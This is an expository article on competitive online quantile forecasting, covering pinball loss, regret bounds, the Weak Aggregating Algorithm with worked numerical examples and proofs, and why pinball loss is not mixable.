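# Competitive Online Quantile Forecasting: Mixing a Pool of Forecasters with Exponential Weights

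## The forecasting game, quantiles and the pinball loss

Competitive online quantile forecasting is a branch of machine learning for repeatedly predicting the level that an uncertain quantity will stay at or below with a chosen probability. A call-centre manager, for instance, may want a number of calls that the day's volume will exceed only one day in ten. A forecaster usually has several sources of advice (trained models, colleagues, simple formulas) and doesn't know beforehand which will do best. The field's methods combine these sources into one forecast, with proofs that the combined forecast does nearly as well as the best source, whatever the data turn out to be. "Competitive" refers to this comparison with the best source, and "online" means that the forecaster learns from each outcome as it arrives.

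### The protocol and the regret

The problem takes the form of a game between a learner and nature, the field's name for whatever produces the data. Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan, in *Competitive online quantile regression* (2020), play it as follows in each round t = 1, 2, …, T:

1. Nature announces a signal x_t, a list of n numbers such as wind speed and temperature.
2. The learner commits to a forecast γ_t.
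3. Nature announces the outcome y_t, a number in an interval [A, B].
4. The learner pays a loss λ(y_t, γ_t).

The learner knows only that the outcomes lie in this interval. This is a mild assumption for wind or solar power, since output cannot go below zero or above what the equipment can produce.

The learner's cumulative loss L_T is the sum of its losses over the T rounds. Alongside the learner stands a pool of experts. An expert is any forecasting strategy at all, and a formula with fixed coefficients counts as much as a person does. Expert i makes its own forecast in every round and runs up its own cumulative loss L_T(i) on the same outcomes. The learner's regret against expert i is the difference

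R_T(i) = L_T − L_T(i).

Regret can be negative, because a mixture sometimes has a lower total loss than every forecaster in it. The aim is an upper bound on R_T(i) that grows more slowly than T, so that any average excess loss per round shrinks towards zero. *Online Learning* (2019), a textbook treatment of regret, notes that the competitor is arbitrary and that the algorithm never needs to know which one it will be compared with.

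Guarantees in this field bound the regret for every T, every sequence of signals and outcomes, and every expert in the pool, without involving probability. Vovk (2001), in *Competitive On‐line Statistics*, stresses that such bounds always hold, whereas a statistician's bound would hold with high probability or on average. They therefore cover data that drift or break off abruptly. They also cover data from an opponent who wants the learner to fail, even one who knows the learner's rule and picks each outcome after seeing the forecast, because the opponent's choices still form one of the sequences to which the guarantee applies.

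The bound still holds against such an opponent, but it means less. Regret compares the learner with an expert on the outcomes that actually occurred. If the outcomes react to the forecasts, as when a large trader's price forecast moves the price, then following the expert from the start would have produced different outcomes, which regret does not measure. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) notes that regret has a simple and intuitive meaning when the adversary is oblivious, meaning that its choices do not depend on the player's. Weather is oblivious in this sense because power forecasts do not affect it, but markets may not be.

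### Quantiles and the loss that elicits them

The q-quantile of a random quantity Y is the value that Y falls at or below with probability q. The median is the 0.5-quantile. If the distribution has jumps, there may be no such value, so the formal definition takes the smallest m for which F(m) ≥ q, where F(m) is the probability that Y ≤ m. In finance, such a quantile is called value at risk. In an example from *Sequential Quantile Prediction of Time Series* (Biau and Patra, 2009), a portfolio with a one-day 5% value at risk of €1 million has a 5% probability of losing more than that in a day.

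To make a learner aim at the q-quantile, the game uses the pinball loss:

λ(y, γ) = q(y − γ) if y ≥ γ, and (1 − q)(γ − y) if y < γ.

With q = 0.9 and a forecast of 100, an outcome of 120 gives a loss of 0.9 × 20 = 18, because the forecast was 20 too low. An outcome of 80 gives a loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, because the forecast was 20 too high. Forecasting too low gives nine times the loss of forecasting too high by the same amount, so the learner should forecast high, but not too high, because the small losses from forecasts above the outcome add up. At q = 0.5, the direction of the error doesn't matter and the pinball loss is half the absolute error.

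The balance between the two sides falls exactly at the quantile. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, shows this by differentiating the expected loss, and the calculation has a plain reading. Raise the forecast from γ by a small amount h. With probability F(γ) the outcome lies at or below γ, and the loss goes up by (1 − q)h. With probability 1 − F(γ) it lies above, and the loss goes down by qh. The net change is

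h[(1 − q)F(γ) − q(1 − F(γ))] = h[F(γ) − q].

So the slope of the expected loss at γ is F(γ) − q. Adding up the slopes between any two forecasts γ < γ′ gives an identity that holds even for distributions with jumps (author's derivation):

E λ(Y, γ′) − E λ(Y, γ) = ∫ (F(s) − q) ds, with s running from γ to γ′.

F(s) is less than q when s is below the q-quantile, so the expected loss falls as the forecast rises towards the q-quantile. F(s) is at least q from the q-quantile upwards, so raising the forecast further never reduces the expected loss. The q-quantile therefore minimises the expected loss.

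More than one forecast can minimize the expected loss. If q is still 0.9 and the outcome is 120 with probability p and 80 otherwise, a forecast of 80 has an expected loss of 36p and a forecast of 120 has an expected loss of 4(1 − p). At p = 0.2, 120 is the better forecast, with an expected loss of 3.2 against 7.2. At p = 0.05, 80 is better, with 1.8 against 3.8. At p = 0.1, every forecast from 80 to 120 has an expected loss of 3.6, because F is flat at 0.9 between those values.

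All of this assumes that Y has a distribution. In the game it may not, and then there is no true quantile to find. The pinball loss can still be used to score forecasts, and its expected value would be lowest at the true quantile if Y had a distribution. A learner with low pinball loss does not necessarily have the right coverage, meaning that a fraction q of outcomes falls at or below its forecasts.

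### Linear quantile regression

A single number is a poor forecast when a signal is available. Koenker and Bassett (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, extended the minimisation from a number to a linear formula. Write x′θ for the sum x₁θ₁ + … + x_nθ_n, with one entry of the signal fixed at 1 so that the formula has an intercept. Linear quantile regression chooses the coefficients θ that minimise the total pinball loss on the data at hand:

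Σ λ(y_t, x_t′θ), summed over the observations.

Each level q has its own θ. If power output varies more on windy days, the fitted lines for q = 0.1 and q = 0.9 spread apart as wind speed rises. A single line through the averages cannot show this spread.

The case q = 0.5, minimising absolute errors, is much older. Koenker traces it to Boscovich and Laplace, and to Edgeworth, who in 1888 proposed choosing both intercept and slope that way. As far as Koenker is aware, nobody was interested in levels other than the median before he and Bassett took up the question in the mid-1970s. The fitted formula behaves like a quantile on its own data. With an intercept, n coefficients, T observations and at most n of them exactly on the fitted surface, the number k of observations strictly below the surface satisfies k/T ≤ q ≤ (k + n)/T. For 1,000 observations, three coefficients and q = 0.9, k is between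 897 and 900.

The usual practice is to fit θ once on past data and apply the resulting formula to new signals, but the formula becomes outdated if the relation between signal and outcome changes. Refitting in every round on all past data often fixes this when the data are well behaved, but it can fail badly on arbitrary sequences. For example (author's construction), let q = 0.5, let the signal always be 1, and let outcomes lie in [−1, 1]. The linear formulas are then constants, and the refitted forecast is the median of past outcomes, taking the smaller value in a tie. If an opponent always picks the end of the interval farther from the forecast, the refitting learner incurs a loss of 1 in every round after the first. The constant forecast 0 incurs only 0.5 per round, so regret grows like T/2 and the average excess loss never shrinks.

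In *Competitive On-Line Linear Regression* (1997), Vovk found the same weakness in ridge regression, a standard refitting method for squared error. In his example, there is one fast-growing signal and the outcomes alternate between 1 and −1. Ridge regression, with its forecasts cut off at ±1, keeps repeating the previous outcome, so its total loss is about 4T, compared with about T for the best linear formula. Competitive prediction methods also update every round, but they spread weight over many formulas and shift it gradually, so an opponent has no sudden switch to exploit.

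Statisticians also use "online quantile regression" in another sense. *Online Quantile Regression* (2024) updates the coefficients by sub-gradient steps, which are small corrections in the direction that lowers the latest loss, and proves that with high probability the error rates are optimal under heavy-tailed noise. *Online Quantile Regression for Nonparametric Additive Models* (2026) applies similar corrections to more flexible formulas, and its proofs take expectations over the distribution of the outcomes. Both papers assume that a random mechanism generates the data and study how quickly the learner recovers it. This gives a stronger conclusion than low regret but requires a stronger assumption.

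### Why the target is the best member of a pool

Without assumptions about the data, no learner can guarantee a low total loss. Whatever it forecasts in [A, B], an opponent can choose A or B as the outcome, whichever gives the larger loss. The forecast qB + (1 − q)A has the smallest worst-case loss, q(1 − q)(B − A), which is the same for both outcomes (author's derivation). With q = 0.9 and outcomes between 0 and 200, this forecast is 180, and the opponent can still force a loss of 18 in every round. Any bound on total loss would have to allow for this, so it would be of no use to a user.

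*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) addresses the same problem in predicting rain or no rain, where no method does better than random guessing in the worst case. It considers the sequences on which the learner does badly. Most of them look random to the experts too, so the experts also do badly and the learner's regret is small. The learner risks large regret on sequences with a pattern that some expert can exploit, so there it must quickly detect that one expert is doing well and start to imitate it.

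For N experts and T days, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected number of mistakes exceeds the best expert's by at most √(T ln(N + 1)/2) + log₂(N + 1)/2 on every sequence. With ten experts and 1,000 days, this bound is about 36 mistakes. If one expert is right on 900 of the days, the algorithm makes at most about 136 mistakes in expectation, compared with 500 for random guessing, even though it isn't told in advance which expert that will be.

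If every expert in the pool is poor, the learner may be poor too and still satisfy its bound. Adding experts makes a good one more likely but raises the permitted excess. In the rain game the permitted excess rises slowly because it depends on N through a logarithm, so very large pools are worth considering, including the infinite pool of all formulas x′θ.

### Where the method came from

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1991) studies yes-or-no predictions with a pool of algorithms, one of which might be good. Every algorithm starts with weight one, and a master algorithm predicts by weighted vote. When the master errs, it multiplies the weight of each algorithm that was wrong by a fixed factor below one. If the best of N algorithms makes m mistakes, the master makes at most a constant times (log N + m) mistakes, on any sequence. Setting the factor to zero would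 eliminate an algorithm after its first error, which works only if some algorithm never errs.

Vovk generalised the idea to other predictions and losses in 1990 with what he named the Aggregating Algorithm. In a 1997 paper he applied it under squared error to a continuum of experts, the set of all linear formulas, and obtained a regret that grows only like n ln T when signals and outcomes stay bounded. He later named the programme competitive on-line statistics.

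Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan were, as far as they knew, the first to apply prediction with expert advice to quantiles. The Aggregating Algorithm does not suit the pinball loss, so they used the related Weak Aggregating Algorithm. They applied it first to a finite pool of trained models and then to all linear quantile regressions at once, with a regret bound of order √T ln T for the second.

Biau and Patra had already done this about a decade earlier. They built a grid of nearest-neighbour forecasters, each of which finds past stretches of a series that resemble the latest one and predicts the quantile of the values that came next. They then averaged these forecasters with weights that decay exponentially in past pinball loss. On 21 series of daily call-centre volumes, the mixture's average pinball loss at the 0.9 level was 12.27, against 19.31 for the best linear autoregressive quantile model.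 At the 0.1 level, the mixture did slightly worse, at 13.71 against 13.22.

Their main theorem, however, assumes a stationary and ergodic series, roughly one whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time and can be learned from long-run averages. It also guarantees the best possible loss only in the limit. The new contribution in 2020 is therefore narrower than its authors supposed. It is an explicit bound against the whole continuum of linear quantile regressions, valid for every bounded sequence and every finite T. *Dynamic cyber risk estimation with Competitive Quantile Autoregression* (2021) extended the bound to time series by using the most recent outcomes as the signal. *Prediction with Expert Advice for a Finite Number of Experts* (2022) surveys the finite-pool theory for practitioners, focusing on the Aggregating Algorithm.

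## Weighting a finite pool by past loss

The Weak Aggregating Algorithm (WAA) forecasts with a weighted average of the experts' forecasts, giving more weight to experts with lower past losses. Kalnishkan and Vyugin designed it for losses on which the older Aggregating Algorithm cannot match the best expert to within a constant (*The Weak Aggregating Algorithm and Weak Mixability*, 2007, extended from a 2005 conference paper). Their guarantee requires the loss to be bounded and, in the simplest version, convex. Convexity means that the loss of a weighted average of forecasts is never higher than the same weighted average of their losses. The pinball loss is convex because its graph consists of two straight lines that meet at their lowest point. If all forecasts and outcomes lie in [A, B], it is also bounded by L = (B − A) max(q, 1 − q). From here on, L without a subscript denotes this bound,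 while L_T and L_T(i) remain the cumulative losses.

### The algorithm line by line

Before the first round, the learner gives each expert i an initial weight p_i > 0, with the weights adding up to 1. Without a reason to favour anyone, p_i = 1/N. The learner also picks a constant c > 0 and sets each expert's cumulative loss L_0(i) to zero. Round t then runs as follows:

1. Set the learning rate η_t = c/√t.
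2. Give each expert the weight w_t(i) = p_i exp(−η_t L_{t−1}(i)).
3. Divide by the total, so that the weights add up to 1: v_t(i) = w_t(i) / Σ_j w_t(j).
4. Read the experts' forecasts γ_t(i) and announce γ_t = Σ_i v_t(i) γ_t(i).
5. Observe y_t, compute each expert's loss ℓ_t(i) = λ(y_t, γ_t(i)), and set L_t(i) = L_{t−1}(i) + ℓ_t(i).

The learner stores only the N running totals, and its own loss does not affect the weights. If two experts start with equal weights and one has lost d more than the other, its weight is the other's multiplied by exp(−η_t d).

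Step 2 applies the current rate to the whole of the past loss. Multiplying the previous weight by exp(−η_t ℓ_t(i)) takes less work, but gives the same result only when the rate is constant. If the rate falls, this shortcut permanently weights early losses more heavily than recent ones. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) warns against it in a related problem, where the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose, because the regret is then no longer under control.

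Kalnishkan and Vyugin's version of step 4 is more general. It computes the weighted average of the experts' losses for each possible outcome, and accepts any forecast whose loss is no greater than that average for every outcome. With a convex loss, the weighted average of the experts' forecasts qualifies, but others may too.

### Three rounds by hand

In an example with q = 0.9 and c = 1, three experts start with equal weights and forecast 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 respectively in every round. The outcomes are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.85 (author's calculation).

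| Round | Weights of the three experts | Forecast | Outcome | Experts' losses | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.767 | 0.70 | 0.090, 0.010, 0.020 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.322, 0.340, 0.338 | 0.769 | 0.50 | 0.010, 0.030, 0.040 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.327, 0.338, 0.335 | 0.768 | 0.85 | 0.225, 0.045, 0.005 | 0.074 |
| 4 | 0.306, 0.345, 0.349 | 0.774 | | | |

For round 2, the rate is 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, and the exponentials of −0.707 times the first-round losses are 0.938, 0.993 and 0.986. Dividing each by their sum, 2.917, gives the weights in the table.

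The weight of the expert at 0.6 rises from 0.322 to 0.327 between rounds 2 and 3, mostly because its loss in round 2 was low. The rest of the increase comes from the falling rate, which by itself moves all weights back towards their initial values.

After three rounds the experts' total losses are 0.325, 0.085 and 0.065, and the learner's is 0.107, so its regret against the best expert is 0.042. The expert at 0.6 has lost five times as much as the expert at 0.9 but still has 31% of the weight. If the same three outcomes kept repeating, its weight would take about 700 rounds to fall to a tenth of the best expert's. The weight of the expert at 0.8 would take about 120,000 rounds to fall to the same fraction, but this does little harm because that expert's average loss is only 0.007 higher than the best expert's.

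### Why the learning rate falls

A learner that adjusts its weights strongly in response to past loss finds a good expert quickly, but it also shifts weight to experts that were merely lucky. With a fixed learning rate, these shifts keep adding to the learner's loss.

Suppose q = 0.5, two experts always forecast 0 and 1, and the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0 (author's construction). Each expert has a total loss of 0.5 over every two rounds. With the rate fixed at 1, the learner forecasts 0.5 in the first round of each pair and has a loss of 0.25. The expert at 1 is now ahead, so the learner forecasts 0.622 in the second round, when the outcome is 0, and has a loss of 0.311. Its regret, the excess of its loss over either expert's, grows by 0.061 per pair and reaches 306 after 10,000 rounds. With the rate 1/√t, the learner's shift toward the expert at 1 shrinks over time, and its regret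 after 10,000 rounds is about 6.

The rate mustn't fall too fast either. If η_t = c/t and one expert loses d more than another in every round, its relative weight is multiplied by exp(−cd(t − 1)/t). This factor never drops below exp(−cd), so the learner always keeps at least a fixed share of its weight on the worse expert. The rate therefore has to go to zero slowly enough that tη_t goes to infinity, as c/√t does.

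If the learner knew T in advance, it could choose a fixed rate suited to it, but when T is unknown, any fixed rate is too high for a long enough game.

### The bound and its proof

For every T, every sequence of outcomes and every expert i, Kalnishkan and Vyugin prove that

R_T(i) ≤ √T (cL² + (1/c) ln(1/p_i)).

The term with ln(1/p_i) accounts for the extra loss from moving weight onto expert i from its starting value, and it shrinks as c grows. The term cL² accounts for the extra loss from reacting to noise, and it grows with c. With equal initial weights, ln(1/p_i) = ln N, and setting c = √(ln N)/L makes the two terms equal and minimizes their sum, which gives a bound of 2L√(T ln N). Kalnishkan and Vyugin compare this with an earlier result of Hutter and Poland, whose method adds random noise to the experts' totals and follows the leader. The bound for that method has a constant of 2√2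 instead of the WAA's 2.

The proof compares two ways of averaging the experts' losses in a round. One is the ordinary weighted average,

ℓ̄_t = Σ_i v_t(i) ℓ_t(i).

The other is the exponential average,

m_t = −(1/η_t) ln Σ_i v_t(i) exp(−η_t ℓ_t(i)).

The exponential average m_t is never larger than the ordinary average ℓ̄_t, and its sum over rounds has a simple form. The argument replaces the learner's loss by ℓ̄_t, then replaces ℓ̄_t by m_t with a small error, and sums over rounds.

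By convexity, the learner's loss in round t is at most ℓ̄_t. The proof uses the shape of the loss function only in this step.

The price of passing from ℓ̄_t to m_t follows from two elementary inequalities, ln x ≤ x − 1 and, for u ≥ 0, exp(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u²/2. Applying the second to each exponential and the first to the logarithm gives

m_t ≥ ℓ̄_t − η_t L²/2.

So the learner's loss in round t is at most m_t + η_t L²/2.

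To sum the m_t, define an exponential average of the experts' total losses at any rate η:

Φ_t(η) = −(1/η) ln Σ_i p_i exp(−η L_t(i)).

Substituting the formula for the weights v_t(i) shows that m_t = Φ_t(η_t) − Φ_{t−1}(η_t). If the rate were constant, these differences would sum to Φ_T(η), because the intermediate terms cancel and Φ_0 = 0. When the rate changes, the Φ_t(η_t) added in round t doesn't cancel with the Φ_t(η_{t+1}) subtracted in round t + 1.

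The power inequality deals with the mismatch. Let r = η_{t+1}/η_t, which is less than 1, and let x_i = exp(−η_t L_t(i)). Since the function x^r is concave,

Σ_i p_i x_i^r ≤ (Σ_i p_i x_i)^r.

Taking logarithms and dividing by −η_{t+1} gives Φ_t(η_{t+1}) ≥ Φ_t(η_t). Therefore no mismatch increases the sum, and m_1 + … + m_T ≤ Φ_T(η_T). If the rate increased over time, the inequality would reverse and the proof would fail.

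All the terms inside the logarithm in Φ_T are positive. Keeping only expert i's term makes the sum smaller and Φ_T larger, so

Φ_T(η_T) ≤ L_T(i) + (1/η_T) ln(1/p_i) = L_T(i) + (√T/c) ln(1/p_i).

The second part is the total added by the replacements, (cL²/2)(1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T). The sum in brackets is at most the integral of 1/√s from 0 to T, which equals 2√T, so this part is at most cL²√T. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

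Kalnishkan and Vyugin state the result for games with finitely many outcomes. Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan repeat that condition when they apply the result to quantiles, although their outcomes fill an interval. This mismatch does not affect the result, because no step above depends on the number of outcomes. Vovk (2018), in *Competing with Markov prediction strategies*, gives essentially the same proof with c = 1 for an arbitrary set of outcomes.

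### A better constant

The elementary inequalities waste a factor of four. When η_t is small, the gap between ℓ̄_t and m_t is close to η_t/2 times the variance of the experts' losses under the current weights. The proof above in effect replaces that variance by L². But losses between 0 and L have a variance of at most L²/4, reached when half the weight has loss 0 and half has loss L. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability, makes this exact for every rate:

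ℓ̄_t − m_t ≤ η_t L²/8.

The other steps stay as they are, and the bound becomes

R_T(i) ≤ √T (cL²/4 + (1/c) ln(1/p_i)).

With equal weights, the best constant is now c = 2√(ln N)/L, twice the earlier value, and the bound is L√(T ln N), half the earlier one. Chernov and Zhdanov (2010) obtained this constant in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss* as a special case of a result that allows older losses to count for less.

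A learner that knows T can do better by fixing the rate at √(8 ln N/T)/L, which lowers the bound to L√(T ln N/2). Not knowing T therefore makes the bound larger by a factor of √2. *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (Harvey, Liaw and colleagues, 2020) states that no analysis of exponential weights with rates of the form c/√t can remove this factor. *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice* (2022) lists as open whether another algorithm can remove it for a general number of experts, and Harvey and colleagues conjecture that it can be avoided for large pools.

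There is also a generic way to handle an unknown T, called the doubling trick. The learner runs the fixed-rate method in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds, starting afresh with a lower rate in each block. This multiplies the fixed-rate bound by 2 + √2, or about 3.4. For three experts, L = 0.9 (outcomes between 0 and 1 at q = 0.9) and 5,000 rounds, the guarantees compare as follows (author's calculation):

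| Learning rate | Regret at most | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| c/√t with c = 1.16, elementary proof | 133 | 0.027 |
| c/√t with c = 2.33, Hoeffding's lemma | 67 | 0.013 |
| Fixed at 0.047, T known | 47 | 0.009 |
| Doubling trick, T unknown | 161 | 0.032 |

In the example worked by hand, the best expert's average loss was 0.022, so even an excess of 0.013 per round would make the learner's loss more than 50% higher than the best expert's. Reducing the permitted excess to a tenth of the best expert's average loss would take about 190,000 rounds. The bound grows slowly with the number of experts, rising only from 67 to 152 over 5,000 rounds when the pool grows from three experts to 300.

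### Choosing c and the initial weights

A poor choice of c does limited damage. If c is k times its best value, the bound grows by the factor (k + 1/k)/2 (author's derivation). An error of a factor of two in either direction raises the bound by 25%, and an error of a factor of ten multiplies it by about five. Kalnishkan and Vyugin's c is half the best value under Hoeffding's lemma, so it guarantees 1.25L√(T ln N), which is better than the bound they prove.

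The right c depends on the units of the data, because only the product of c and a loss enters the weights. A forecaster who switches from gigawatts to megawatts must divide c by 1,000. Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan used c = 0.01 for three models of wind and solar power, a value they estimated from the largest losses on their training data. This value can't be compared directly with c = 1 in the hand-worked example, because the losses were in different units. Their mixture's loss for the median of wind power averaged roughly 140 an hour, so c times a typical loss was about 1.4. In the hand-worked example it was about 0.05, which is why the weights there barely moved.

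The bound L is also often larger than necessary. Hoeffding's lemma depends only on how far apart the experts' losses can be in the same round, and two pinball losses on the same outcome differ by at most max(q, 1 − q) times the distance between the forecasts. For experts who always forecast between 0.6 and 0.9, the maximum difference is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Replacing 0.9 with 0.27 raises the best c to 7.8 and lowers the 5,000-round bound from 67 to 20 (author's derivation). After the same three outcomes, the weights would be 0.16, 0.40 and 0.44. The learner must know the spread of the forecasts beforehand to use this tighter bound, though later methods can adapt to the scale of the losses as they go.

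Unequal initial weights tighten the bound against some experts and loosen it against others. Suppose the learner gives a trusted model 0.8 and two newcomers 0.1 each, with L = 0.9 and c = 2.33. The 5,000-round bound is then 40 against the trusted model and 103 against each newcomer, instead of 67 against all three. The same formula covers an infinite list of experts if their initial weights add up to 1.

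Although all these values of c guard against the worst sequence, exponential weights can still do well when one expert is plainly better. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2018) shows this for losses in [0, 1], assuming that each round is an independent draw from the same distribution and that the best expert's expected loss is lower than every other's by at least Δ. ("Hedge" is another name for exponential weights.) With η_t = 2√(ln N/t), the expected regret against that expert is at most (4 ln N + 25)/Δ however long the game lasts, and the learner doesn't need to know Δ. The constants are loose, so with three experts and Δ = 0.1 the bound is 294, which improves on the worst-case bound only after about 79,000 rounds.

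The fixed rate and the doubling trick don't adapt in this way. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that both have regret of order √(T ln N) even when one expert always has loss 0 and the rest always have loss 1. In that case, with three experts and 5,000 rounds, the fixed rate from the table, rescaled to losses between 0 and 1, gives a regret of about 26.5, and the falling rate gives about 1.3 (author's calculation). The fixed rate has to be low enough for all 5,000 rounds, so it is far too low in the first 50, when the learner should be dropping the bad experts. Mourtada and Gaïffas therefore recommend the falling rate even when T is known in advance.

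The falling rate can be lower than necessary. When several experts are nearly as good as the best and their losses closely follow its losses, a higher rate would be safe because the differences between their losses contain little noise. Mourtada and Gaïffas construct such a case in which the falling rate has regret of order √(T ln N), while some methods that adapt to the observed losses have regret of only order ln N.

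### How a mixture can beat every expert

The learner can end with a lower total loss than every expert because the loss is convex. With the pinball loss, the loss of the averaged forecast equals the average of the experts' losses when all the experts are on the same side of the outcome, and is strictly lower when there are experts on both sides.

Both cases occur in the hand-worked example. In round 2 all three forecasts were above the outcome of 0.5, and the learner's loss of 0.027 equalled the weighted average of the experts' losses. In round 1 the outcome of 0.7 fell between the forecasts. The average loss was 0.040 and the learner's was 0.007, lower than any expert's.

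*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, credits Larrick and Soll with the term "bracketing", used in research on combining human judgements when two estimates fall on either side of the truth. Averaging the two is better than picking one at random when they bracket the truth, and equally good when they don't. Grushka-Cockayne, Lichtendahl and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to quantiles in *Quantile Evaluation, Sensitivity to Bracketing, and Sharing Business Payoffs*. They argue that a good scoring rule should give a combined quantile a better score than a randomly chosen forecaster's only when the forecasts bracket the outcome.

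To beat the best expert over a whole game, the mixture needs experts whose errors switch between too high and too low. Suppose the outcome is always 0.5 and q = 0.9, and two experts alternate between forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6, one starting at 0.4 and the other at 0.6 (author's construction). Each has an average loss of 0.05 per round. The WAA's weights stay close to one half, so its forecast stays close to 0.5, its loss is almost zero, and its regret is about −0.05T. If both experts always forecast too high, averaging their forecasts does no better than their average loss, and the learner relies entirely on shifting weight between them.

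The WAA is not guaranteed to find the best mixture. Its weights depend on how each expert does alone, and an expert with a poor record may still be valuable because its errors offset another's. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) addresses the harder problem of matching the best fixed weights in hindsight. Its method adjusts the weights by gradient descent, moving them in small steps that reduce the loss of the combined forecast.

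### Choosing one expert at random

Sometimes the learner cannot announce an average. For example, a depot that can send out either 10 or 20 lorries cannot use a forecast of 14.3. With some loss functions, a compromise between two reasonable forecasts is also worse than either. Kalnishkan and Vyugin prove that without the general form of convexity that their version of step 4 requires, no deterministic rule can keep regret below a fixed fraction of T, even with two experts.

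Randomisation removes the need for convexity. The learner computes the weights v_t(i) as before, draws one expert with those probabilities and copies its forecast. Its expected loss in round t is then exactly ℓ̄_t. The proof used convexity only to show that the learner's loss was at most ℓ̄_t, so the rest of the proof is unchanged and the same bound holds for the expected regret, for any bounded loss.

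When averaging is possible, choosing at random is a poor alternative under the pinball loss because it gives up the benefit of bracketing. In the hand-worked example, the randomised learner's expected total loss is 0.157, against 0.107 for the averaging learner. The randomised learner's actual total also varies around its expectation. With L = 0.9 and 5,000 rounds, the probability that the total exceeds its expectation by more than 78 is at most 5%, by a standard concentration inequality (author's calculation). That margin is larger than the regret bound.

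Randomisation also weakens the guarantee against a hostile opponent. The randomised learner must hide its current draw from the opponent, whereas the averaging learner can reveal its forecast. Suppose the only permitted forecasts are 0 and 1, and one expert always forecasts 0 while another always forecasts 1. An opponent who sees the draw can make the learner wrong in every round, but one of the two experts is wrong in at most half of them. Harvey and colleagues show that an opponent who sees only earlier draws can still push the regret above order √T, by a factor of about √(ln ln T), if it can also decide when the game ends.

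## Why quantile forecasts cost the square root of time

The WAA's regret bound grows like √T. But for some other losses, a learner can keep its regret against the best of N experts below a constant times ln N, however long the game lasts. With three experts and outcomes between 0 and 1, a forecaster scored by squared error can keep its regret below 0.55, while the WAA's bound for the 0.9-quantile was 67 after 5,000 rounds. The difference comes from the shape of the loss function, and no algorithm can remove it.

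### The Aggregating Algorithm

The constant bounds come from Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm (AA). It weights experts by past loss as the WAA does, but its learning rate η never changes. It also turns the weights into a forecast differently. For each possible outcome y, it computes the exponential average from the WAA's proof,

m_t(y) = −(1/η) ln Σ_i v_t(i) exp(−η λ(y, γ_t(i))),

and then looks for a forecast whose loss is no greater than m_t(y) for any y. The WAA only has to match the ordinary weighted average, which is never smaller, so the AA's target is harder to meet.

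If such a forecast exists in every round, the regret bound follows quickly. The WAA's proof carries over, without the error term that it added in every round for replacing one average by the other. With equal initial weights, the result is

R_T(i) ≤ (ln N)/η for every T and every expert i.

A higher η gives a smaller bound but a harder target. For some losses, no η > 0 works at all.

### Mixable losses

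Suppose the outcome is either 0 or 1. The two possible losses of a forecast γ then form a point in the plane, (λ(0, γ), λ(1, γ)). Kalnishkan and Vyugin call a point a superprediction if some forecast has losses no larger than the point's coordinates. The superpredictions are therefore the forecasts' own points and everything above and to the right of them. The AA can meet its target if (m_t(0), m_t(1)) is a superprediction.

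This is easy to check after a change of coordinates that maps each point (s₀, s₁) to (exp(−ηs₀), exp(−ηs₁)). In the new coordinates, the AA's target is the weighted average of the experts' points. If the transformed set of superpredictions is convex, it contains every weighted average of its points, so a suitable forecast always exists. A loss is mixable if the transformed set is convex for some η > 0.

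Vovk proved that mixability is necessary as well as sufficient for keeping regret below a constant. If some strategy can do this against two experts, the loss is mixable.

Logarithmic loss is the simplest example. The forecast γ is the probability of outcome 1, and the loss is −ln γ if the outcome is 1 and −ln(1 − γ) if it is 0. With η = 1, the transformation turns the two losses back into the probabilities (1 − γ, γ), and these points lie on a straight line as γ varies. The set below that line is convex. The AA's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities, and its regret is at most ln N.

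Squared error on [0, 1] is mixable up to η = 2, which gives a regret of at most (ln N)/2. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth show in *Tight worst-case loss bounds for predicting with expert advice* (1994) that this bound also holds for outcomes between 0 and 1. The AA's forecast usually differs from the weighted average of the experts' forecasts. In one of their examples, two experts forecast 0 and 0.7 with weights 2/7 and 5/7, so the average is 0.5, but the AA must forecast more than 0.52.

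### Why the pinball loss is not mixable

For outcomes 0 and 1, a forecast γ has pinball losses (1 − q)γ and q(1 − γ). As γ rises from 0 to 1, the point with these losses as coordinates moves along a straight segment from (0, q) to (1 − q, 0). The transformation turns this segment into a curve. If u is the first new coordinate, the second is exp(−ηq) u^(−q/(1 − q)), which is convex in u for every η > 0. The weighted average of two points on the curve therefore lies above it, outside the transformed set.

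When q = 0.5, η = 1 and two equally weighted experts forecast 0 and 1, the AA's target is a loss of at most 0.219 whether the outcome is 0 or 1 (author's calculation). No forecast can meet this target, because its losses on the two outcomes add up to 0.5, so one of them is at least 0.25. Under squared error with η = 2, the same experts give a target of 0.283, and the forecast 0.5 meets it with a loss of 0.25 on both outcomes.

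The spread of the experts' losses pushes the AA's target below their average loss. A curved loss compensates for this, because the loss of a middling forecast is then also below the average. Haussler and colleagues make this exact for smooth losses and two outcomes. Write ℓ₀(γ) and ℓ₁(γ) for the losses on outcomes 0 and 1, with primes for derivatives. The smallest constant that can multiply ln N in the bound, for large N and T, is the largest value over γ of

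(ℓ₀′ ℓ₁′² − ℓ₁′ ℓ₀′²) / (ℓ₀′ ℓ₁″ − ℓ₁′ ℓ₀″).

For squared error this ratio is 2γ(1 − γ), which has a maximum of 1/2 at γ = 0.5. For the pinball loss, both second derivatives are zero, so the denominator is zero while the numerator is q(1 − q), and no finite constant works.

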